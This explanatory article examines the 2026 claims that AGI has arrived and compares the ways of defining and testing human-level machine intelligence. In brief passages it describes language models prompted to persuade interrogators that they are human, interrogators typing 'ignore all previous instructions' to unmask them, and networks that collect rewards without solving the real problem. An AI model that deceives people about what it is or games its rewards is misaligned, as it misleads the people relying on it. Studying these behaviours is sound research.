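# Claims that machine intelligence has passed a threshold: what they mean and what supports them

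## The claims made in 2026 and the words they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Chess programs, translation software and face recognition each do one kind of work. Researchers have long asked whether a machine could match people across the whole range of thinking, and what would follow if it did. In 2026 some of the best-known people in the industry said that it had happened. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X, "AGI has arrived." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth and level of cognitive ability. On 22 November Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote, also on X, "Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that he was replying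 to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Among academics, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that general intelligence is already here.

All of these are threshold claims, statements that machine intelligence has passed a point that matters, but the points are of different kinds. Huang's is a level of ability, which a system either has or lacks on a given day. The singularity concerns the pace of progress. It means a period of technical change so fast that forecasts from before it fail. In principle, either claim could be true while the other is false. If one company's model equalled an educated adult at everything but nobody ever managed to improve on it, AGI would have arrived without a singularity. There could also be a singularity without AGI, if AI systems sped up AI research beyond anyone's power to forecast but still could not drive a car through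 an unfamiliar city. Musk makes both kinds of claim in his post, because in the sentence before his welcome he writes that "super intelligence has arrived", which is a claim about a level of ability.

### The basic terms

The systems in dispute are large language models, which are programs containing a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set those values by having the program repeatedly predict the next word in passages of text, and adjusting the values slightly whenever the prediction is off. Predicting the next word well requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and early models already did things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems. GPT-6 Astra, which the company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, set off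 that month's claims.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that can act, because other software carries out what it writes. The model writes a command, the software opens the web page or runs the program, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is complete or the attempt fails. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI's demonstration video for Astra, in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

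Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare such systems with each other or with people. Every test also needs a harness, the software around the model that controls what input it receives, what information is kept from one step to the next, and which tools it may use. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. On a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

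AGI is a looser term than any of these. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces it to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper was soon forgotten. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term while working on a book with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and others. They wanted a name for systems that could address a wide range of problems, unlike the programs popular at the time, which could each do only the one task they had learned. "General" therefore referred to breadth, which is separate from skill. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI now usually requires both breadth and a human level of skill, though people disagree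 about how much of each.

Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Most researchers treat it as a milestone well beyond AGI, though Kahn observes that public discussion often blurs the two. As a result, two people who agree on every fact about today's machines may still disagree about whether AGI is here, because one expects AGI to outdo every expert and the other expects it only to perform about as well as an ordinary office worker.

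The remaining terms describe a process. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. For instance, a model that writes more efficient training software helps its makers train a successor, which may write even better training software. If this makes progress keep speeding up without more human effort, the result is an intelligence explosion. That phrase goes back to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician Irving John Good, as Ziua News recalls in *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026). In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea of the singularity as a threshold past which people's ability to anticipate the future could be fundamentally inadequate. Writers on the subject usually expect an intelligence explosion to lead to a singularity. AI tools that only make human researchers somewhat faster would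 not amount to an intelligence explosion or a singularity.

### Huang in March, August and September

Huang had already said in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI was here. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and asked whether that might happen within the next five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had "said a billion" and "didn't say forever," so the test required only that the business reach that value, not that it last.

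In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang suggested something small: an agent might create a digital influencer or a simple social application that became an instant success. A lot of people would use it for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". But he put the odds of "100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA" at "zero percent".

Huang's March claim came with a definition, but he named no company that an agent had built, so by that definition the claim was a guess about what an agent could do. Kahn notes that few AI researchers accept the definition. Most of them have in mind a vast range of human cognitive skills, and building a successful business may not require all of them.

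Huang also has a modest view of what intelligence is, which helps explain his readiness to use the word. Later in the same conversation he described intelligence as a loop of perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning. He called it "a functional thing" and a commodity, and contrasted it with humanity, in which he included character, compassion, determination and tolerance for pain. His claim about machines therefore doesn't cover those qualities, even if other people think human-level intelligence must include them.

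His later remarks are harder to reconcile. On an earnings call in August, according to TechSpot, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Limiting AGI to certain tasks removes most of the meaning of "general".

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's September post was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who heads Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The day before, Lochmiller had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra, gave a short timeline of the company's models, and said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that another 400,000 processors were to follow. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that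 Huang did not mention his March standard, the billion-dollar company, and he did not offer another.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, responded within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, expects to sell many more, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web fairly adds that none of this makes the claim false. Huang's interest would matter less if he had given evidence that others could check. He gave none, so readers have only his word, and his interest is a reason to doubt it.

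### Brockman at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had used the word more cautiously three days before Huang. In the spring he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". R&D World reported that he expected the technology to remain "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some very basic ones, but that its weakest abilities would improve until an AI could do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer.

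At the press briefing for Astra on 3 September, he said, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he connected this with computer use, the model's ability to fill in forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages as a person would. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date its creation to about this time, and said of Astra, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios, he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

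He also told reporters, "I think we're there," but left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The launch posts from OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

An interview Brockman recorded before the announcement shows how wide he meant the margin to be. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" because people bring their own definitions to it. He said of the system that would qualify, "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model", and he thought OpenAI would cross most people's AGI threshold somewhere in that range. That is partly a forecast about opinion. It could come true because models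 improved or because people accepted a lower standard, and Brockman's wording does not distinguish between the two.

### Three questions for any such claim

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, examined both men's September statements a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had defined AGI, specified a test for it or said how much evidence would be enough, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

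The finding needs a qualification in Brockman's case, because The Next Web says he was relying on OpenAI's own definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. None of his remarks quoted in the press state that definition. OpenAI's charter, published three years after its founding, uses a different one, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so a system might meet one definition but not the other.

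The "generally smarter" wording would not have settled much either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the phrase refers to, what the AI is smarter at, and under what conditions and with what tools or memory. Her questions apply well beyond OpenAI's phrase, and they reduce to three that need answers before anyone can check a threshold claim.

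Huang and Brockman had different abilities in mind. In March, Huang meant starting a business that becomes valuable, if only for a while. In the spring, Brockman meant doing nearly any intellectual task at a computer. Meeting either standard would not show that a machine can learn a trade on the job or look after a child, and a person who takes "general" to include those abilities will think the claim false.

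A claim that compares a machine with humans may refer to the median adult, a well-educated adult, the best specialist in each field, or everybody together. Changing the comparison group can make a true claim false, even if the machine stays the same. For example, a system may write better contracts than most people but worse ones than a good lawyer.

Even a clear definition of a threshold leaves open what evidence would show that a system has passed it. Speakers have offered benchmark scores, staged demonstrations and their own impressions, which differ greatly in how far an outsider can check them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build the billion-dollar company in Huang's March test, but said "it's a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, has built one.

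The same questions apply to claims about the singularity. The ability is improving AI itself, and the comparison is with the human researchers who have done that work until now. The evidence has to be a series of measurements over time, because a single result cannot show that progress is speeding up.

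## What it means for intelligence to be no longer uniquely human

The phrase "no longer uniquely human" can refer to several claims about machines. A single example is enough to establish some of them, while others need evidence about everything people can do.

1. Some machine has an ability that only humans used to have.
2. Some machine is as good as humans at one given ability.
3. One and the same machine is as good as humans at every ability.
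4. One and the same machine is better than every human at every ability.

A single machine or animal that has an ability disproves the claim that only humans have it. For example, many scientists thought that only humans made tools until 1960, when Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and fish for termites with them. Chimpanzees are far worse toolmakers than people, but that didn't matter because the claim was about having the ability at all.

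Showing that a machine equals people at an ability takes more evidence than showing that the ability is not uniquely human. To show that a machine translates as well as people do, somebody has to measure both. To show general parity, meaning that one machine is as good as people at every ability, somebody has to measure every ability, and a single failure refutes the claim. Suppose a machine matches people at ninety-nine abilities but cannot learn a new board game by watching others play. It refutes ninety-nine claims of human uniqueness but does not have general parity. Uniqueness claims can therefore be refuted one after another for decades before any machine reaches general parity.

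The last two statements also require a single machine to have a person's breadth of ability, though in practice nobody means literally every ability. Separate programs for chess, translation and reading X-rays could each match people at one job without any of them having that breadth.

Intelligence is a harder case than toolmaking because it is a collection of abilities that come in degrees. If having some degree of these abilities is enough, intelligence was not uniquely human even before computers, since chimpanzees and crows have it too. If the word means the whole human range of abilities, intelligence remains uniquely human until something else matches people across that range. A speaker may have evidence for the weaker claim while the audience takes it to be the stronger one.

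### Which humans the machine has to match

How a machine compares with humans depends heavily on which people take the test. In a hypothetical test, a machine and various people diagnose 100 skin rashes from photographs, and the machine gets 78 right.

| Comparison group | Correct out of 100 | Is the machine at least as good? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person (the lowest scorer) | 9 | Yes |
| Median adult | 31 | Yes |
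| Typical trained dermatologist | 74 | Yes |
| Best dermatologist | 93 | No |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the machine had reached human level even though the hospital's best doctor was much better. If the machine had scored 60, it would still have beaten the median adult by a wide margin, but any ordinary dermatologist would have served patients better. The median adult is a low standard for diagnosing rashes because most adults have never learned to do it, but a high standard for conversation because nearly everyone has practised it since early childhood.

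The choice matters even more when the claim covers many abilities. The best dermatologist is probably not the best contract lawyer, so a machine that had to match the best expert in every field would face a standard no human meets. At the other extreme, almost every task has someone who does it badly, so a machine that only had to match one person on each task could be worse than nearly everyone at everything.

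The computer scientist William Rapaport suggests in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that people often compare a machine with a particular kind of human without noticing that they have chosen one. An ordinary user who chats with a language model and notices nothing odd is implicitly comparing it with other ordinary people. An expert who probes for missing features of intelligence is comparing it with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of those features. The user and the expert can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same answers.

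### Turing's game

Conversation is a good test of these distinctions because it can touch on almost any subject. The British mathematician Alan Turing based the best-known test of machine intelligence on it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and almost at once replaces it with a closely related question meant to be clearer. To answer the original question, Turing would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from common usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

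Turing based his test on a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type their answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The human baseline is therefore how often a man succeeds in misleading the interrogator. Typing hides looks and voices, and the questions can cover many subjects. In Turing's own examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

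Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this was a separate prediction and not the criterion. People sometimes treat the 70% figure as the pass mark.

Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could fail at the game, so failure proves little. Turing replied that the objection would not matter if a machine did play well.

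### The three-party test of 2025

Many people tried to build a program that could pass the Turing test, but none succeeded until language models arrived. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simplified version of the test. Each interrogator talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then decided which it was. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so by this measure they could not tell. However, they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 still passed for human less often than people did.

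Their next experiment, which first circulated in 2025, removed the ambiguity. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then decide which was the person. The machine won only if the interrogator chose it over the person, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person should win about half its games.

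The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, messages were limited to 300 characters, and the median game had eight messages. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

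The models received one of two prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules and some recent news. The longer prompt added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. As a control, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

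The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. Meta made LLaMa-3.1-405B, and OpenAI made the GPT models.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
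| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's result shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games. Jones and Bergen also repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

A machine that people could not tell from a human would win only half the time, but GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time. The interrogators were responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people, and they mistook it for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real stranger does.

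With the basic prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of its games. They chose correctly in the other 64%, which would have satisfied Turing's prediction even though the model lost to people more often than it won. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

A newer model did better at that part of the task. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as their human participants and asked it to write its own role prompt. Their only added instruction was to match the length of the human's answers. The game was in Finnish, and they expected the model to fail because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English. In 36 final verdicts, the judges were right 17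 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. There were too few games to rule out that Finnish judges do somewhat better than chance.

### What the interrogators were judging

The San Diego interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were right most often, but it is unclear whether these tactics helped or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Jones and Bergen suggest that later studies could recruit experts, reward accuracy or let people practise with feedback. Until someone runs such studies, the result applies to ordinary, untrained interrogators. Anyone claiming that a machine can pass for human therefore needs to specify the people it competes with and the people who judge.

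The Finnish judges often looked for slang and colloquial grammar as signs of a human writer, and were wrong more often than right when they did. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones asked a separate group of people to read transcripts of earlier conversations. These readers took GPT-4o for a human 84% of the time when it had been prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes.

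Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks cannot fully explain the machines' wins, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But a trick could achieve that if, for example, an interrogator treats slang as the mark of a human, since a machine that uses slang will then beat a real person who writes carefully. A better reason for taking the result seriously is that the undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games, even though they asked more questions about logic and mathematics and could quiz each other about campus life.

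Segersven and Henttonen think that critics who speak of mere mimicry underrate how much a person has to know to talk like a member of a community. They treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular group, so the result can vary by group. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

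These experiments show that a machine can pass for human in a short typed conversation with an ordinary judge, and that some models, given a suitable prompt, do so as well as people do. The experiments did not measure everything that a long friendship or a difficult negotiation requires.

### The AI effect

In 1950, a machine that could pass the Turing test would have seemed a strong candidate for intelligence. Now that some machines can, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. His remark could be seen as an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence once machines have it. The usual example is chess, which people had long regarded as a high point of human reasoning. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute calculation.

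Turing described an early form of the same reaction. He listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noticed that describing how a machine could do one of them made little impression, because people thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

On one reading of the AI effect, critics narrow their definition of intelligence to protect human uniqueness. Turing suspected this motive, writing that people like to believe in human superiority and that the feeling is probably strong in intellectuals because they value thinking so highly. An experiment by the psychologists Santoro and Monin gives this some support. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 participants read an article on the AI revolution and the other half read one on the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone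 then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes such as personality and morality, which people see as distinctively human.

So news of AI progress can change what people think matters about being human. But Santoro and Monin asked about human nature, not about what counts as intelligence, and they did not look specifically at researchers who criticise claims about AI. Even if a critic has this motive, the criticism may still be right.

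The other reading is that each success taught people something about the task. Chess seemed to need general intelligence because people who can master it can usually learn a good deal else. Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, which gave people good reason to stop treating skill at chess as evidence of general intelligence.

ELIZA's result supports this second reading for the Turing test. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA's 23%, although GPT-4o can write programs and ELIZA only follows a short script. Many interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. The tie shows that the test did not rank the two systems by intelligence, so Bergen has evidence for his view that does not depend on a wish to protect human uniqueness.

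Each of the two readings can be true of different critics. One way to tell them apart is to ask which other abilities a critic expected to accompany a given ability. Someone who said that good conversation would require mathematical reasoning has learned something if a machine converses well without it. If the machine can also reason mathematically, and the critic then asks for a sense of humour, retreat becomes the more likely explanation. The Deep Blue defence is harder to use against current language models because the same model can converse, write software and solve mathematical problems, so a critic now has to name the missing abilities. However strongly people think conversation indicates intelligence, the machine can still converse, so the original uniqueness claim remains false.

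### The parallel with animals

Researchers who study animal minds have had this argument for more than a century. After Goodall's discovery, her mentor, Louis Leakey, remarked that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. New Caledonian crows also make hooked tools in the wild. The dispute later extended to planning. In experiments, apes have kept tools they would not need until hours later, and ravens have chosen tools for later use. Sceptics answer that an animal may keep a tool because past rewards have made it attractive, without imagining the future.

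Their answer follows Morgan's canon, a rule proposed in the 1890s by the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. The same caution makes sense for machines. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that IQ tests and medical licensing exams may measure the right thing in people but rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which may answer from memory or by a shortcut. Before crediting a model with medical reasoning, a researcher should check whether the model saw the questions in training.

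The rule becomes a bias when researchers apply it only to animals or machines and take human reasoning for granted. The philosopher Cameron Buckner finds this bias in debates about neural networks, the type of program that includes language models. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, he argues that four common criticisms each depend on a biased comparison with humans. The criticisms are that the networks need too much data, break easily, can't be inspected, and learn to collect rewards without solving the real problem. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that critics examine the machine's performance closely but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent. He calls the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human performance "anthropofabulation." For example, a critic might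 fault a model for inventing a reference while assuming that people always remember correctly where they read something.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further mistakes. The first, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to overlook a side condition that made a model fail even though it had the ability. This can be hard to judge, as GPT-4.5's two scores show. 73% is the better measure of what the model can do if the basic prompt merely left out information about how to play the game, but 36% is fairer if working out how to seem human is part of the ability. Jones and Bergen point out that any AI system needs some instructions, since without them a model would fail trivially by admitting what it is. They also concede that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slang-using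 19-year-old.

The other mistake is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a machine is really competent at something because it does it differently from humans. Turing met this attitude in people who found every mechanical method base. Still, the method sometimes matters. A student who has memorised the answers may get the same mark as one who understands the subject, but only the second will do well when the teacher changes the questions. If a machine's unfamiliar method keeps working on new problems, its difference from ours is no reason to deny the ability.

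## Definitions of human-level intelligence and how one system fares under each

Nobody can test a machine on every human ability, so people who define AGI have chosen narrower measures: paid work, success in simulated worlds, rank among skilled adults, speed of learning, and scores on psychological tests. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which measure they choose. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

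### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two requirements in this definition. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing every action. A model that drafts good contracts only while a lawyer guides it through each clause fails the second requirement.

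To show that a system meets the definition, somebody would have to list the kinds of work in an economy, weight each by its value, and compare the system with the people who do it. The system would have to outperform people at work that makes up more than half of the total value. The result could depend on whether "work" includes physical work. If computer work made up 60% of the value in one country and 40% in another, a system that outperformed people at all computer work but could do nothing else would be AGI in the first country but not in the second.

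The definition measures something people care about, since it bears directly on jobs. Its main weakness is that economic value depends on markets as well as ability. Translation becomes cheaper once software can do it, so a system that masters translation also shrinks translation's share of valuable work. The definition also leaves out unpaid work that takes a good deal of intelligence, such as bringing up one's own children.

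### Achieving goals across environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that mentions neither people nor money. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that an agent can act in and that gives it observations and rewards in return, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula adds up the agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

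Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments have a small K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones.

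Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program in every case. The value of K also depends on the programming language, so two researchers using different languages could rank the same pair of agents differently. The formula has no pass mark for human-level intelligence, and setting one would first require working out a person's score. Researchers have built practical approximations, such as José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. It generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different levels and speeds, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

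### A grid of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested replacing the single line with a grid. As Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains, they classify a system by the breadth of its abilities and by its level of performance. The grid has a narrow and a general column, and these were some of their placements at the time:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
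|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

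"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a machine that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The grid can show that some disputes about AGI are partly about what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." In the grid's terms, he is placing language models in the general column. Someone who replies that they still make childish mistakes is talking about which row they belong in, and both could be right. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

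The grid's main weakness is that Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark for it would need but did not build one. Two laboratories could agree on the wording of "Competent" and still place the same model in different rows because they tested it on different tasks.

### Learning new skills efficiently

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as a machine that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. The idea of judging a system by how it learns comes from the computer scientist François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that, with enough practice material, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. If one person learns a card game in three hands and another needs three thousand to play it equally well, they will get the same mark on a test of skill, but the first will probably do better at a new game.

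According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment, build a model of how it works, identify a goal, and plan a way to reach it. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is strong evidence of this kind of learning, but "any skill a human can" covers far more than games. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test.

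It is also unclear when to start counting. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes after it enters a game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also considers the training that came before. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people after reading far less. A defender of language models could answer that a human child doesn't start from nothing either, because evolution has already shaped its brain. There is no agreed way to convert that inheritance into an amount of text, so a full comparison of efficiency isn't possible yet.

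### Ten cognitive domains

In October 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, defined AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they drew on the tests that psychologists use on people and on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Fortune (2026) calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. The team tested ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, so a system that scored 100 would be AGI.

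They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The results are now dated, but they show how the definition works. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* discusses the results in detail.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
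| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A chatbot may seem to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can make a system look more capable than it is. A search tool, for example, can hide a model's failure to correctly recall facts it learned in training.

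This definition is the easiest of the five to check because it includes a list of abilities and a pass mark. Its weakness is that the list comes from research on people. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, so a psychologist can infer a good deal about untested abilities from a few tests. GPT-5's scores don't follow that pattern. A machine with high marks in all ten domains might still lack an ability that the list omits because nearly every adult has it.

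### Combining ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. But adding up points doesn't work that way. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the last one. Its overall score depends on the type of average:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | Tenth root of (90⁹ × 10) | About 72 |
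| Harmonic mean | 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) | 50 |

In the arithmetic mean, a point counts the same in any domain, so the nine high scores largely make up for the low one. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a very low score pulls it down more. The harmonic mean uses the sum of the scores' reciprocals, to which the single score of 10 contributes 1/10, the same as all nine scores of 90 combined.

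A second system that scores 75 in every domain gets 75 on all three averages, which is lower than the uneven system's arithmetic mean but higher than its other two averages. Which average is right depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. On a history exam, strong answers about the Romans can offset weak ones about the Vikings, but a pilot who can't land is of no use to an airline, however well they do everything else.

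Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is like the pilot's job, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs lasting memory. He starts from a formula that includes all three averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten domain scores, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, the geometric mean. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

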